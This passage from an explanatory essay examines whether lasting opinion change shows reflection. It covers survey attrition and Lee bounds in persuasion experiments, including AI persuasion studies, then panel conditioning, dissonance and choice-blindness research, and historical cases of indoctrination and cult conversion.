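Loss that differs between the groups is more serious, because the people who remain in each group may no longer be alike. In *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017) give the example of phone calls in favour of Hillary Clinton that discourage Trump supporters from answering a later survey. The treatment group would then look keener on Clinton even if the calls changed nobody's mind. Equal return rates don't rule this out, since one group could lose 50 Trump supporters and the other 50 Clinton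 supporters.

Dropping out can also depend on how much someone's opinion changed. Suppose 100 people hear an argument, while opinion in the control group stays the same. Half of them move 20 points and keep 10 points of that shift three months later, and the other half never move. The average effect falls from 10 points to 5, a retention ratio of 0.5. But if the argument bored the people it failed to persuade, and only half of them return, the average effect among the 75 who come back is 6.7 points. Dividing that by the original 10 gives a ratio of 0.67.

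Researchers can correct this by calculating the immediate effect for the same 75 people. That effect was 13.3 points, so the ratio is 0.5 again. Hackenburg and colleagues did this when they followed up their AI conversations.

Calculating the ratio only among returning participants doesn't help if whether people return depends on what happened to their opinions after the earlier surveys. Suppose instead that 25 of the 50 people who moved kept their whole change and 25 lost it, so the true ratio is still 0.5. If all 25 who kept it return, but only 15 of those who lost it do, the ratio among returning participants is 25 / 40, or 0.63, and the error can't be detected from the earlier surveys.

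### Reweighting and filling in missing answers

Reweighting gives more weight to returning participants who resemble those who dropped out. If all the older participants return but only half of those under 30 do, each young person who returns counts twice. This works if the young people who dropped out have the same opinions, on average, as those who returned, but not if they dropped out because they had lost interest in the topic and gone back to their old views.

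Researchers can also assume that everyone who dropped out returned to their original opinion, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand did to check their conspiracy results. This assumption is usually cautious, but it isn't the worst case, because some people may have moved past their starting point in the opposite direction. It can also exaggerate an effect if belief falls in the control group too, as it did in the study of antisemitic conspiracy theories. Filling in old answers for missing controls would then keep the control average too high, and the treatment would seem to have reduced belief by more than it did.

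### Lee bounds

In 2009, the economist David Lee proposed a method that calculates the smallest and largest effects compatible with the difference in return rates, without guessing the missing answers. As *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains, these limits apply to the people who would answer the survey whichever group they were in.

The method assumes that the treatment affects people's willingness to answer in only one direction. If it discourages some people, it must not encourage anyone who would otherwise have dropped out.

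In a hypothetical experiment with 1,000 people in each group, 900 controls return (90%) but only 800 treated people (80%). Under Lee's assumption, all 800 would also have returned if they had been in the control group. The 900 controls include people like them, plus about 100 whom the treatment would have driven away. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) sets out why the difference in return rates gives this number. Random assignment puts about the same share of such people in both groups. The share of control responses to remove is therefore:

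share to trim = (0.90 − 0.80) / 0.90 ≈ 0.11

Nobody knows which 100 controls these are, so researchers try the two extremes. They first remove the 100 controls with the highest support for the policy, then put them back and remove the 100 with the lowest. If the treated people who returned have an average support of 50, the results might be:

| Controls included | Number | Average support | Treatment effect |
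|---|---|---|---|
| All who returned | 900 | 44 | 6 |
| Without the 100 highest | 800 | 39 | 11 |
| Without the 100 lowest | 800 | 49 | 1 |

The effect at follow-up is therefore somewhere between 1 and 11 points, before allowing for sampling error. If the immediate effect in these people was 10 points, the retention ratio could be anything from 0.1 to 1.1. A gap of ten percentage points in return rates is enough that the opinion change could have almost completely decayed or fully persisted.

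*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, shows how much the usefulness of the bounds can vary. On one task, the treatment made people less likely to hand in a document, so the researchers trimmed 23.7% of the control group. The estimated effect was −4.96, with bounds of −7.01 and −3.34, so it was negative even in the extreme cases. On another task, they trimmed 29.3%. The estimate was 0.77, with bounds of −1.58 and 1.90, so even the direction of the effect is unknown.

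*Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (Okamoto, 2023) notes that the one-direction assumption is sometimes doubtful and that many researchers find the bounds too wide to be informative. The assumption matters most when return rates are equal in both groups, because Lee's method then trims nobody, and the estimate could still be biased if the treatment drove some people away while persuading others to stay.

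### Attrition in two AI experiments

About 69% of the 4,055 people in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues answered the follow-up survey. The AI's lead over the humans remained after both reweighting and bounding, but the claim that 1.9 points of the AI's effect persisted also depends on which members of the control group returned.

Counting the people who did not return could lower the AI's average effect from 1.9 points to roughly 1.3 (0.69 × 1.9). This assumes that the control group returned at a similar rate and that everyone who stayed away had lost the whole effect.

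A treatment can also drive people away before anyone has measured its effect. *Dialogues on Democracy*, which tested AI fact-checks on Republicans who believed fraud had changed the 2020 election, lost these shares of participants:

| What the AI did | Experiment 1, survey page | Experiment 1, chat | Experiment 2, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated that the claim was wrong | 3.55% | 6.87% | 12.38% |
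| Answered the person's own evidence | 5.83% | 15.05% | 14.05% |
| Appealed to the person's values | 7.11% | 12.55% | – |
| Debated cats and dogs | – | – | 14.89% |

In the first experiment's chats, more than twice as many participants dropped out when their evidence was answered as when they were simply told they were wrong. Perhaps the people most annoyed by the answers gave up.

The researchers checked their results by filling in people's original ratings where later ones were missing. In the first experiment, answering people's evidence lowered belief by 3.73 points more than the plain statement did, or 3.70 points with the filled-in ratings. In the second, the effect compared with the debate about pets fell from 3.56 to 2.92 points but was still statistically significant.

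Lee bounds would be a harder test for the chats in the first experiment, because they would require trimming about 9% of the plain-statement group. That trimming could easily move the group's average by more than the effect.

### Remembering the last survey

Panel conditioning occurs when answering one survey changes how people answer the next. The questions may prompt people to think, which *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) calls the cognitive stimulus hypothesis. This possibility makes it harder to use persistence to detect reflection, because the survey itself might cause some of the reflection.

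People may also remember an earlier answer and repeat it, and a control group does not remove this problem. Suppose the average rating right after a conversation is 60 in the treatment group and 50 in the control group. If everyone repeats their answer a month later, the measured effect is still 10 points and the retention ratio is 1, even if their opinions have since changed. Broockman and colleagues warn of this bias but note that it can't always be present, since many long-term experiments find rapid decay.

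When people give the same answer in a follow-up survey, it is hard to tell whether they are repeating an answer they remember. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), who studied how well members of a survey panel remembered their answers after four months, point out that people may also give the same answer because their opinion has not changed.

Research on large survey panels is mostly reassuring. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* found little evidence that conditioning distorts the estimates from its national American panel. *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* (2024), a study of an Australian panel, found little support for the cognitive stimulus hypothesis. NORC describes the results for online panels as mixed, with many studies finding little or no conditioning. It also stresses separating conditioning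 from attrition, because experienced panel members are the ones who didn't drop out.

However, if 1,000 experienced panel members all repeat their old answers, their average will still match that of 1,000 newcomers as long as public opinion has not moved. A panel's averages can therefore be accurate even if remembered answers would exaggerate persistence in an experiment. People also probably remember a rating they gave straight after a long argument about one statement more easily than one answer among fifty.

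Asking for opinions before the treatment seems to be less of a problem. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston say that many researchers avoid this for fear of changing the results. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (2025) tested the practice in six classic political science experiments with 13,163 people and supports its use. This evidence makes it safer to take a baseline, but it doesn't show whether people repeat their answers months later.

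To measure how much remembered answers affect later ones, researchers could randomly choose some people in both groups to skip the survey straight after the treatment. Suppose the effect at three months is 6 points among people who answered that survey and 4 points among those who skipped it. Answering it would then account for about 2 points of the apparent persistence. Broockman and colleagues similarly suggest staggering the interviews at random or adding new people at later surveys. Researchers can use a fresh control group to check whether repeated surveys have changed the controls' answers, but they also need treated people who have no earlier answer to repeat.

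People may also give the answer they think the persuader wants, and disguising the follow-up helps with this. Chaiken used a disguised telephone survey, and its different response scale also made it harder for students to repeat an earlier number.

### A cheaper way to reach people again

Broockman and colleagues designed their method for field experiments, which lose people at every stage. In their main example, canvassers reach a quarter of the voters they visit, and 7% of people answer a first telephone survey. At these rates, a conventional experiment with two follow-up surveys would cost over $1 million. They estimate that their design would give equally precise results for about $20,000.

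Researchers using this design first invite people from a list, such as the electoral register, to complete an online survey. Canvassers visit only those who complete it, because people who have answered once are likely to answer again. In the researchers' experience, about 75% answered again online, compared with 35% by telephone. Canvassers also visit the control group, but talk about something unrelated, such as recycling. This shows who in the control group opens the door, so the follow-up surveys can leave out people in either group who did not.

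The surveys also combine several questions into one score, which reduces the noise in people's answers. The number of participants an experiment needs is proportional to 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between baseline and follow-up answers. In the researchers' data, combining questions raised ρ from about 0.5 to 0.9. This lowers 1 − ρ² from 0.75 to 0.19, so the experiment needs about a quarter as many people.

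The baseline survey also shows whether the people who dropped out of each group held different opinions at the start, but not whether they later changed back.

Broockman and colleagues tried the design with canvassers who wanted to increase support for legal abortion in Los Angeles County. The survey came from the University of California, Berkeley, and the canvassers came from a local LGBT centre, so voters had little reason to connect them. The baseline survey had 1,982 participants, and canvassers reached about 450 voters. Of those voters, 81% answered a follow-up survey after one week and 79% after five weeks.

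The conversations had no detectable effect, and the confidence intervals ruled out an increase of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. This is some evidence that repeated surveys alone do not lead people to report the change that canvassers want. The results apply only to people who open the door and answer surveys, and the online participants were slightly more educated and politically active than other voters.

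### When no decline is detectable

The abortion result is informative because its confidence intervals were narrow enough to rule out all but very small increases. A claim that an effect did not fade likewise needs intervals narrow enough to rule out all but a very small decline.

Suppose an effect falls from 10 points to 8, with a 95% confidence interval for the decline of −2 to 6 points. The decline is not statistically significant, but the true loss could be more than half of the effect. To show persistence, researchers should decide in advance the largest decline they would consider negligible, called an equivalence margin.

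If the margin is 3 points, an interval of −2 to 6 for the decline is inconclusive. An interval of −1 to 2.5 would support a claim of persistence, because every decline in it is smaller than 3 points. An interval of 0.5 to 2.5 would too, even though that decline is statistically significant.

The margin has to suit the size of the original effect. A 3-point margin is less than a third of a 10-point effect but as large as the whole of a 3-point effect. Narrow intervals also require large samples, since halving an interval's width takes about four times as many participants.

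Researchers can mistake a loss of statistical significance for decay. Suppose the first survey estimates an effect of 5 points, with a confidence interval of 1 to 9, and the follow-up estimates 4 points, with an interval of −1 to 9. The second estimate is not statistically significant, but the effect may hardly have shrunk.

### When the first effect is small or lucky

A retention ratio is unstable when the immediate effect is small. If the follow-up effect is exactly 4 points and the immediate effect is between 8 and 12, the ratio is between 0.33 and 0.5. If the follow-up effect is 0.8 points and the immediate effect is between 0 and 4, the ratio could be 0.2 or any larger number. Uncertainty in the follow-up effect widens the range further, as it did for the corrected fact-check ratios.

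Averaging such ratios across topics makes the problem worse. If one effect falls from 10 points to 5 and another rises from 0.5 to 1, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their average of 1.25 suggests growth. Adding up the effects at each time point before dividing gives 6 / 10.5, or 0.57, which is a better summary.

Following up only the experiments with large first effects can make opinion change appear to decay when it hasn't. Suppose 100 messages each have a true effect of 4 points that never fades, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. About 25 of the estimates will exceed 6 points, and these will average 7.8. If researchers follow up only these 25 and measure the effects again with independent errors, the average will be about 4, giving a retention ratio of 0.51 even though nothing faded. The drop would be smaller if they surveyed the same people again, because some of the error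 comes from who was in each group and would carry over to the second survey.

Selecting results by their later effects exaggerates persistence instead, as in the Stanford list of lasting changes on democratic reform. Researchers can avoid both problems by deciding which effects to follow up before they see the first results, and then reporting all of those effects.

### Checking a claim of durability

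A reader can check most of these points in a published study:

- How many people returned from each group, including the control group, and how many dropped out before the first measurement?
- Did the researchers calculate the immediate and later effects for the same people?
- Does the effect remain if dropouts went back to their old opinions, and do the Lee bounds exclude zero?
- Could participants have remembered their earlier answers, or guessed who was behind the follow-up?
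- How large a decline does the confidence interval allow?
- Was the immediate effect large enough for a retention ratio to mean much?
- Did the researchers follow up every effect they measured, or only the largest?

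## Why can people hold on to changes they never thought through?

Even a well-run follow-up survey can show that a change of opinion lasted, but not why it lasted. Some changes last even though the person never weighed the reasons for them, because the new opinion fits something they have already done, said or chosen.

### Changing an opinion to fit an action

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict. A man who has just told a stranger that a dull task was enjoyable can't take his words back, but he can feel better by deciding that the task wasn't so dull.

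Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested this by paying people either $1 or $20 to say they had liked a boring task. According to Macmillan's *Support for Dissonance Theory Using the Induced Compliance Paradigm*, those who received $1 later reported liking the task more than those who received $20. The usual explanation is that $20 is a good enough reason to tell a small lie, but $1 is not, so the people paid $1 brought their opinion into line with what they had said.

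The psychologist Daryl Bem explained such results without assuming that people feel any discomfort. His theory of self-perception holds that people often work out their own attitudes as they would someone else's, by looking at behavior. An onlooker who saw a man praise a task for $1 would assume he liked it, but wouldn't assume so if he had been paid $20. The man may reason about himself in the same way.

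People may also want to stay consistent with a commitment. In *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) asked householders for a small favour, such as displaying a little sign about safe driving. About two weeks later, those who had agreed were much more willing than others to have a large sign on their front lawn. Freedman and Fraser measured what people agreed to do, so their results don't show that anyone's opinion of road safety changed. But each favour a person does is one more act for her opinions to be consistent with, and closed groups can exploit this by asking for a little more each time.

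### The 2024 replication

The best-known evidence for dissonance has recently become less secure. In the standard experiment, students write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose. Experimenters remind some students that they are free to refuse and tell the others to write it. Students who feel free can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should change their opinions more than the others.

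Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 students. In most laboratories the policy was a rise in tuition fees. A third group wrote about other policies the university might look into. These are the averages on 9-point scales:

| Essay | Felt free to refuse | Support for the policy afterwards | Change since an earlier survey |
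|---|---|---|---|
| For the policy, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| For the policy, simply instructed | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| On other policies, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Writing in favour of the policy shifted their opinions by about half a point compared with writing about something else, though most students still opposed it.

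Some critics replied that the instructed students might have experienced dissonance too, because they had also felt fairly free, with an average near the middle of the scale. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer in *When Replication Fails* that nine earlier studies reported support for the theory even though their instructed groups had felt freer still. They accept that one failed replication does not disprove dissonance theory. But the 1983 experiment they modelled theirs on had only ten people in each group, so its very large effect was not strong evidence.

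The cause of the half-point effect is unclear. Students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other policies, which Vaidis and colleagues consider evidence against self-perception. But among students who had argued for the policy after being reminded they could refuse, the most uncomfortable ended up supporting it least, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people change their opinions to relieve discomfort. The students may have found some of their own arguments persuasive, in which case part of the change came from thinking about reasons, though only those on one side.

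The replication also can't show whether the change lasted, because the laboratories measured opinions straight after the essay. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) cites a 1979 experiment in which an attitude change after this kind of act persisted for two weeks. That experiment had 70 participants across seven conditions.

### The forbidden toy

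There is older evidence of a longer-lasting effect in children. OpenTextBC's *Changing attitudes by changing behavior* describes an experiment in which a researcher told children not to play with an attractive toy, threatening some harshly and others mildly. None of them played with it while the researcher was away. Afterwards, the mildly threatened children liked the toy less than they had at the start, and less than the harshly threatened children did. The harsh threat gave children a clear reason for leaving the toy alone, whereas those who heard only the mild one may have concluded that they didn't much want it.

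*Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (Freedman, 1965) tested whether such an effect lasts. Children who had obeyed a harsh or mild threat not to play with a toy got another chance to play with it several weeks later, when the threat no longer applied. Those who had received the mild threat were more likely to avoid the toy than those who had received the harsh one.

Freedman watched what the children did, so they had no earlier rating to remember and repeat. Memory of the ban can't easily explain the result either, since the other children had heard a more frightening version of it. But Freedman retested only children who had obeyed. If the mild threat stopped fewer children, those it stopped may have been less interested in the toy from the start.

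Neither threat gave the children any information about how enjoyable the toy was. If the mild threat put them off the toy for weeks, the change lasted even though they hadn't weighed any reasons for it.

### Liking what one has chosen

People also seem to like things more after choosing them. In a typical experiment, participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. Psychologists long took this "spreading" of the ratings as evidence that people change their preferences to justify their choices.

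Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman gives both Lisbon and Prague 4 out of 6 as holiday destinations. Ratings are imprecise, and her true liking is 4.5 for Lisbon and 3.5 for Prague. She therefore chooses Lisbon. If her second ratings happen to match her true liking, the result is:

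spread = (4.5 − 4) − (3.5 − 4) = 1

The researcher would record a one-point spread, although the woman likes both cities as much as before. Someone who had always preferred Prague would choose Prague and show the same spread, so averaging over many people doesn't remove the error.

The same mistake can affect studies of repeated choices. Chen and Risen discuss an experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and the third. The children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, as if turning it down had made them like it less. But a child who picks sticker A over sticker B probably liked A more all along. That leaves three possible orders of preference: A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. B ranks above C in only one of them, so if the three are equally likely, children should take the rejected sticker about 33%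 of the time even if their preferences never changed.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's general mathematical proof is incorrect, although it holds in a particular case. Stable preferences therefore don't necessarily produce spreading, but they can, as the holiday example shows, so researchers still need a way to rule them out as the explanation.

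Chen and Risen's solution is a control group that rates everything twice and only then chooses. Any spreading between the two ratings in this group can't result from the choice. Some studies with this control found no additional effect of choosing, while others found that only the chosen items rose or only the rejected ones fell. *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change* (2010) found an effect.

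Sharot and colleagues used a similar control in the longest follow-up. Participants rated 80 holiday destinations and made hypothetical choices between pairs of them, while a computer made the choices for a control group. After people chose between two equally rated places, they rated the chosen one higher than before, and they still did two and a half to three years later. The computer's choices had no such effect.

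At the end of the study, the control group made its own choices between the same places. Its ratings of the places it later chose had already risen in the first session, as Chen and Risen would predict, but by less than in the group that had chosen for itself. Existing preferences therefore explain some of the immediate effect, but probably not all of it.

The evidence that the effect lasted for years is much weaker. Only 18 of the 39 participants returned, nine from each group. Sharot and colleagues found no significant decline, but with so few people they could have missed a large one. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two studies by other researchers. The effect stayed constant for 30 minutes in one and had disappeared after 90 minutes in the other.

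Such changes may also involve reflection. Someone who has to choose between two equally rated cities may compare them properly for the first time and notice that she cares more about the sea than about architecture. Researchers can rule this out by having people choose without seeing the options. Alós-Ferrer and Shi note that some such experiments have found spreading, but *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reports none among 44 participants.

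### False feedback about one's own opinions

Researchers can also separate a choice from the preferences behind it by misleading people about what they chose. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) did this with political opinions at Lund University in Sweden, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. Participants used a tablet to rate 12 policy statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). One statement was about returning control of schools to the state.

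An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant. The tablet had secretly moved two of these answers to the opposite side of the scale, so that someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have disagreed. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong. They corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own.

Everyone rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later. Because the tablet had picked at random which answers to alter, the unaltered ones serve as a control. The effects below are in points towards the false answer, and they include the altered answers that people had corrected:

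| | Participants | Effect after a few minutes | Effect after about a week | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 140 | 12.8 | 4.6 | 0.36 |
| Experiment 2 | 232 | 12.1 | 7.3 | 0.60 |

When people had accepted a false answer, 41% of their ratings a week later in the first experiment, and 47% in the second, were still on the opposite side of the scale from their original view. For unaltered answers, the figures were 12% and 17%.

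The effect of a newspaper opinion piece also shrinks by about half in ten days. The topics and participants differ too much for a precise comparison, but the effect of a false record of one's own opinion seems to last about as long as the effect of a published argument. If so, the fact that an opinion lasted a week or so is very weak evidence that the person got it from an argument.

False feedback does not always have a lasting effect. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a Singaporean experiment in which a computer misled people about which of two faces they had found more attractive. Two weeks later, the false feedback had no detectable effect on their ratings of the faces. Perhaps people can find more to say for a policy than for a face, which would help them hold on to a new opinion of the policy.

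### Where the reasons come from

Strandberg and colleagues tested whether giving reasons matters by randomly assigning half of the participants to explain each answer and the other half only to confirm it. Combining both experiments, they estimate that people who had only confirmed a false answer moved about 20 points towards it within minutes and were still about 10 points closer to it a week later. Those who had explained it moved about 30 points and were still about 20 points closer a week later.

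Part of this difference may come from who accepted the false answers. Participants who had to explain their answers corrected about 55% of the altered ones, while those who only confirmed them corrected 45%. The gap could be due to chance, but if explaining helped people with firm opinions notice the error, the people who still accepted a false answer would have been easier to persuade. There is also no clear evidence that explaining made the opinion change fade more slowly. The change was larger from the start among those who explained, so more of it remained after a week.

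The explanations were sincere, but they can't have been the reasons for the original answers, because the participants had originally answered the opposite way. Psychologists call this confabulation. A student who had opposed state control of schools might see an answer on the tablet saying she supports it, and explain that it would make funding fairer. She might repeat the point to a friend that weekend and later notice a news story about a badly funded school. A month later, an interviewer would hear a well-argued opinion and couldn't tell from it that the change began with the tablet's error.

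Asking people for their reasons would not reveal the error. In earlier experiments by the same research group, people explained choices they had never made much as they explained real ones, with similar content and emotion.

Outside the laboratory, tablets rarely alter people's answers, but people do make casual remarks and agree to favours before thinking them through. If they later have to defend what they said or did, they will look for arguments in its favour, and those arguments can sustain the opinion after they forget the remark or favour.

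### Is the later arguing a form of reflection?

Someone who believes that lasting opinions are reflective could reply that it doesn't matter how the student came to support state control of schools. She has since thought about fair funding and finds the argument convincing, so she has weighed reasons, only later than usual.

Strandberg and colleagues see the participants' behaviour as a reasonable response to odd evidence. A person who half remembers disagreeing with a statement, and then sees a record of herself agreeing, might sensibly settle somewhere in between. But the record is evidence about what she thinks, not about who should run schools. At most, it suggests that she once had good reasons for supporting state control, and in this case she had no such reasons.

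If having to explain an answer helped people notice that it was wrong, then looking for reasons can undo an accidental change as well as entrench it. But the experimenter asked people only why they agreed or disagreed, which invites reasons for one side. People who talked for longer before accepting a false answer did not change more than those who talked briefly. Talking time is a crude measure of thought, but this result does not support the idea that careful weighing caused the change.

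It matters whether the student's thinking could have led her back to her original view. To test this, researchers could alter the answers of a random half of participants on one issue, then randomly assign everyone to one of three groups. One group would defend the answer on the screen, another would read and weigh the best arguments on both sides, and the third would do nothing. A week later, the researchers would compare the opinions of people who had started with the same view but seen different answers.

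Suppose the false feedback creates a gap of 20 points, which shrinks to 10 in the group that did nothing. If it shrinks to 2 among people who weighed both sides, their thinking has largely undone the effect of the feedback. If it is still 18 among those who defended their answer, their arguments have mostly preserved whichever opinion the tablet gave them. The reply would then hold for weighing both sides but not for defending an answer.

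Researchers could also tell people about the altered answer and ask for their opinion again. Strandberg and colleagues revealed the deception only after the last survey, so their results can't show whether participants would have changed their minds on learning of it. A student who no longer supports state control after learning of the switch was probably still relying on the false record. If she continues to support it, her new reasons may be enough to convince her, or she may not want to contradict what she has told her friends. Even if her reasons do convince her, an opinion that began with an altered answer may not count as her considered view.

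## What do indoctrination and cult conversion show about durability?

The altered answers on the tablet still influenced people a week later, but governments and religious groups have sometimes tried to change beliefs for life, by controlling what people hear, whom they meet and what happens to them if they disagree. If such indoctrination works, people can hold a belief for decades without ever having weighed the reasons for it, so a belief's durability isn't enough to show that someone reflected on it. Durability could even be evidence against reflection if indoctrinated beliefs outlast the ones people reach by thinking.

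Indoctrination often doesn't last, although this objection assumes it does. Many prisoners and religious converts soon went back to their old lives and views. But some Germans who grew up under the Nazis still held extreme views about Jews half a century later.

### Coercive persuasion in Chinese prisons

Coercive persuasion is an attempt to change someone's beliefs by controlling their surroundings, relationships and information. Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) used the term in *Coercive Persuasion* for the treatment of American civilians whom the Chinese Communists imprisoned in the 1950s. They divided the process into unfreezing, changing and refreezing.

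In their view, opposing pressures hold a belief in place, and unfreezing upsets the balance. An exhausted prisoner whose cellmates harangue him every day may still refuse to sign a false confession because he fears losing his integrity. Interrogators can add to the pressure or weaken his resistance, for example by persuading him that signing wouldn't be dishonest. Once he wants to change, his captors supply arguments, information and people to imitate. In refreezing, other people reward and share the new belief, and it becomes part of how he sees himself.

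One prisoner held out for a long time and then made confessions he didn't believe. His interrogator and cellmates kept arguing with him, and he grew close to the cellmates, the first Chinese people he felt he had known intimately. He began to describe his past in their terms and eventually came to believe he had been a spy. Schein and colleagues found no evidence that any of the prisoners had worked for the American government.

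The psychiatrist Robert Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese in Hong Kong about the same programme, which the Chinese called thought reform. He described surroundings in which the authorities control all communication, demand constant confession and treat their doctrine as beyond question. People whose own experience conflicts with the doctrine learn to distrust that experience.

Many Americans feared that such methods had converted large numbers of soldiers in the Korean War. An air force surgeon claimed in a speech, reported in the newspaper article *Brainwashing in Korea*, that about 70% of captured American soldiers had become traitors. Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners for the army, found plenty of collaboration but little conversion. According to the blog Global Dashboard, captors got a prisoner to admit that America had faults, write and sign a list of them, and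 then share his views in a group discussion or a radio broadcast. Most prisoners did something like this that seemed trivial to them.

Small commitments like these can change people's opinions, but Schein and colleagues report that most of the collaboration involved no change of ideology. The captors had made the prisoners easier to control by undermining their ties to one another, but this did not convert them to communism.

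A few of the imprisoned civilians seemed to have been won over. When they reached Hong Kong, they said they had deserved their punishment and the Chinese had treated them well, but they later described a brutal imprisonment. Lifton, too, judged that thought reform had largely failed to win Westerners over to communism.

Refreezing is one possible explanation. Captors can choose a prisoner's cellmates, but they can't make his family and friends accept his new beliefs once he is home. Schein and colleagues thought the programme had worked better on parts of China's own population, who went on living among people with the same official beliefs.

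However, we can learn little from these cases about how fast indoctrinated beliefs decay. Schein and colleagues interviewed only 15 civilians, three to five years after their imprisonment. They deliberately chose people who had either been influenced or resisted successfully, so the sample can't show what share changed back. It is also hard to tell whether someone lost a belief or stopped pretending to hold it. If 20 prisoners praise their captors on release and only two still do so four years later, the other 18 may have changed their minds again, or 15 of them may never have believed what they said.

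### Joining and leaving the Unification Church

In the 1970s a similar fear arose about new religious movements, particularly the Unification Church, whose members regarded its founder, Sun Myung Moon, as the Messiah. Parents heard that the church's conversion methods were nearly irresistible and their effects irreversible. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their new faith.

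In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), the sociologist Eileen Barker describes testing these claims by following more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend one of the movement's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join. Some 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. The psychologist Marc Galanter followed 104 potential converts in the United States around the same time, and Barker describes the results as remarkably similar.

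When Barker said on the radio that the movement had fewer than 150 members in Britain, the chair of an anti-cult group protested that he knew of hundreds of people who had joined. Both could have been right, because so many recruits had left.

Barker concluded that the Unification movement's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. Critics reply that keeping almost 4% of workshop guests is a remarkable success. Only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward to commit themselves. They then went home to their families and jobs, whereas Unification converts often devoted their lives to the movement. The comparison is rough, since people who agree to a residential workshop are probably more interested than the average person at a rally.

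Part of the dispute is about what "brainwashing" means. The CIA, in *Brainwashing from A Psychological Viewpoint*, had already criticised the use of the word for everything from mass education to the intensive re-education of a few individuals. If brainwashing means a technique that converts almost anyone, Barker's figures are strong evidence against it. But sociologists such as Benjamin Zablocki and Stephen Kent associate it with keeping members rather than recruiting them, and a group that fails to attract nine guests in ten could still make it very hard for those who join to leave.

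Even on that definition, the Unification Church was not very effective, because most recruits left voluntarily within two years. Barker later found that a large majority of the first generation born to members had also left. Her figures describe membership, though, and people can leave a movement while still believing its teachings, or stay after they stop believing them.

It is also unclear how many of the conversions were unreflective. Barker doubted that outside pressure fully determined people's decisions, but also doubted that they had chosen without any pressure. A history graduate who spent weeks comparing Moon's theology with his own beliefs might have reflected a good deal before joining, and again before leaving.

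### What states have taught

The best evidence that indoctrination can last comes from studies of whole populations. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, compared Germans who grew up under the Nazis with other generations. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) compared people who had lived in communist East Germany with those who had lived in the capitalist West. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, studied Chinese students who had used old or new politics textbooks at school. These are their main results:

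| Study | Who differed | Time since the regime or schooling ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voigtländer and Voth | Germans born in the 1930s | 51 and 61 years | 5.8 percentage points more committed antisemites |
| Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln | Former East Germans | 7 years | 14.5 to 17 points more likely to want the state to provide financial security |
| Cantoni and colleagues | Students who used the new textbooks | About 1 to 4 years | 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on views of government and markets |

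### Antisemitism after the Nazis

Voigtländer and Voth used national surveys from 1996 and 2006. They counted people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a 7-point scale to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims. The 5.8-point difference, adjusted for education and other characteristics, was in addition to a rate of 3.6% among everyone else. Older people were generally more antisemitic, but the difference was still 3.9 points among Germans born before 1950.

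Nobody had asked the same people these questions in 1945, so the share who kept their beliefs is unknown. If 20% of the 1930s generation had been committed antisemites as children, the 9.4% in the later surveys would be nearly half of that group, but if 90% had been, it would be only about a tenth. The result shows that some extreme beliefs lasted, though most may have disappeared.

Deaths make the comparison even harder. Men born in the 1920s had also grown up under the Nazis, yet they were not unusually likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which suffered very heavy losses. That would be an extreme form of attrition, with the people who held the strongest beliefs the least likely to live to answer the survey.

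The study also can't directly isolate the effect of schools, because Nazi teaching was compulsory everywhere and there were no untaught children for comparison. Voigtländer and Voth point to schools and the Hitler Youth partly because the numbers of radios, cinema seats and party members in a town did not predict a larger effect. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, which could have shaped their opinions too.

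The generation's excess of antisemitism was largest in places where antisemitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912. This makes it more likely that antisemitic teaching was responsible, because teaching that confirmed what children heard at home could produce this pattern, while wartime hardship alone would not obviously do so. *Taught to hate*, Voigtländer and Voth's own summary (2015), adds that families and social surroundings could protect children to some extent.

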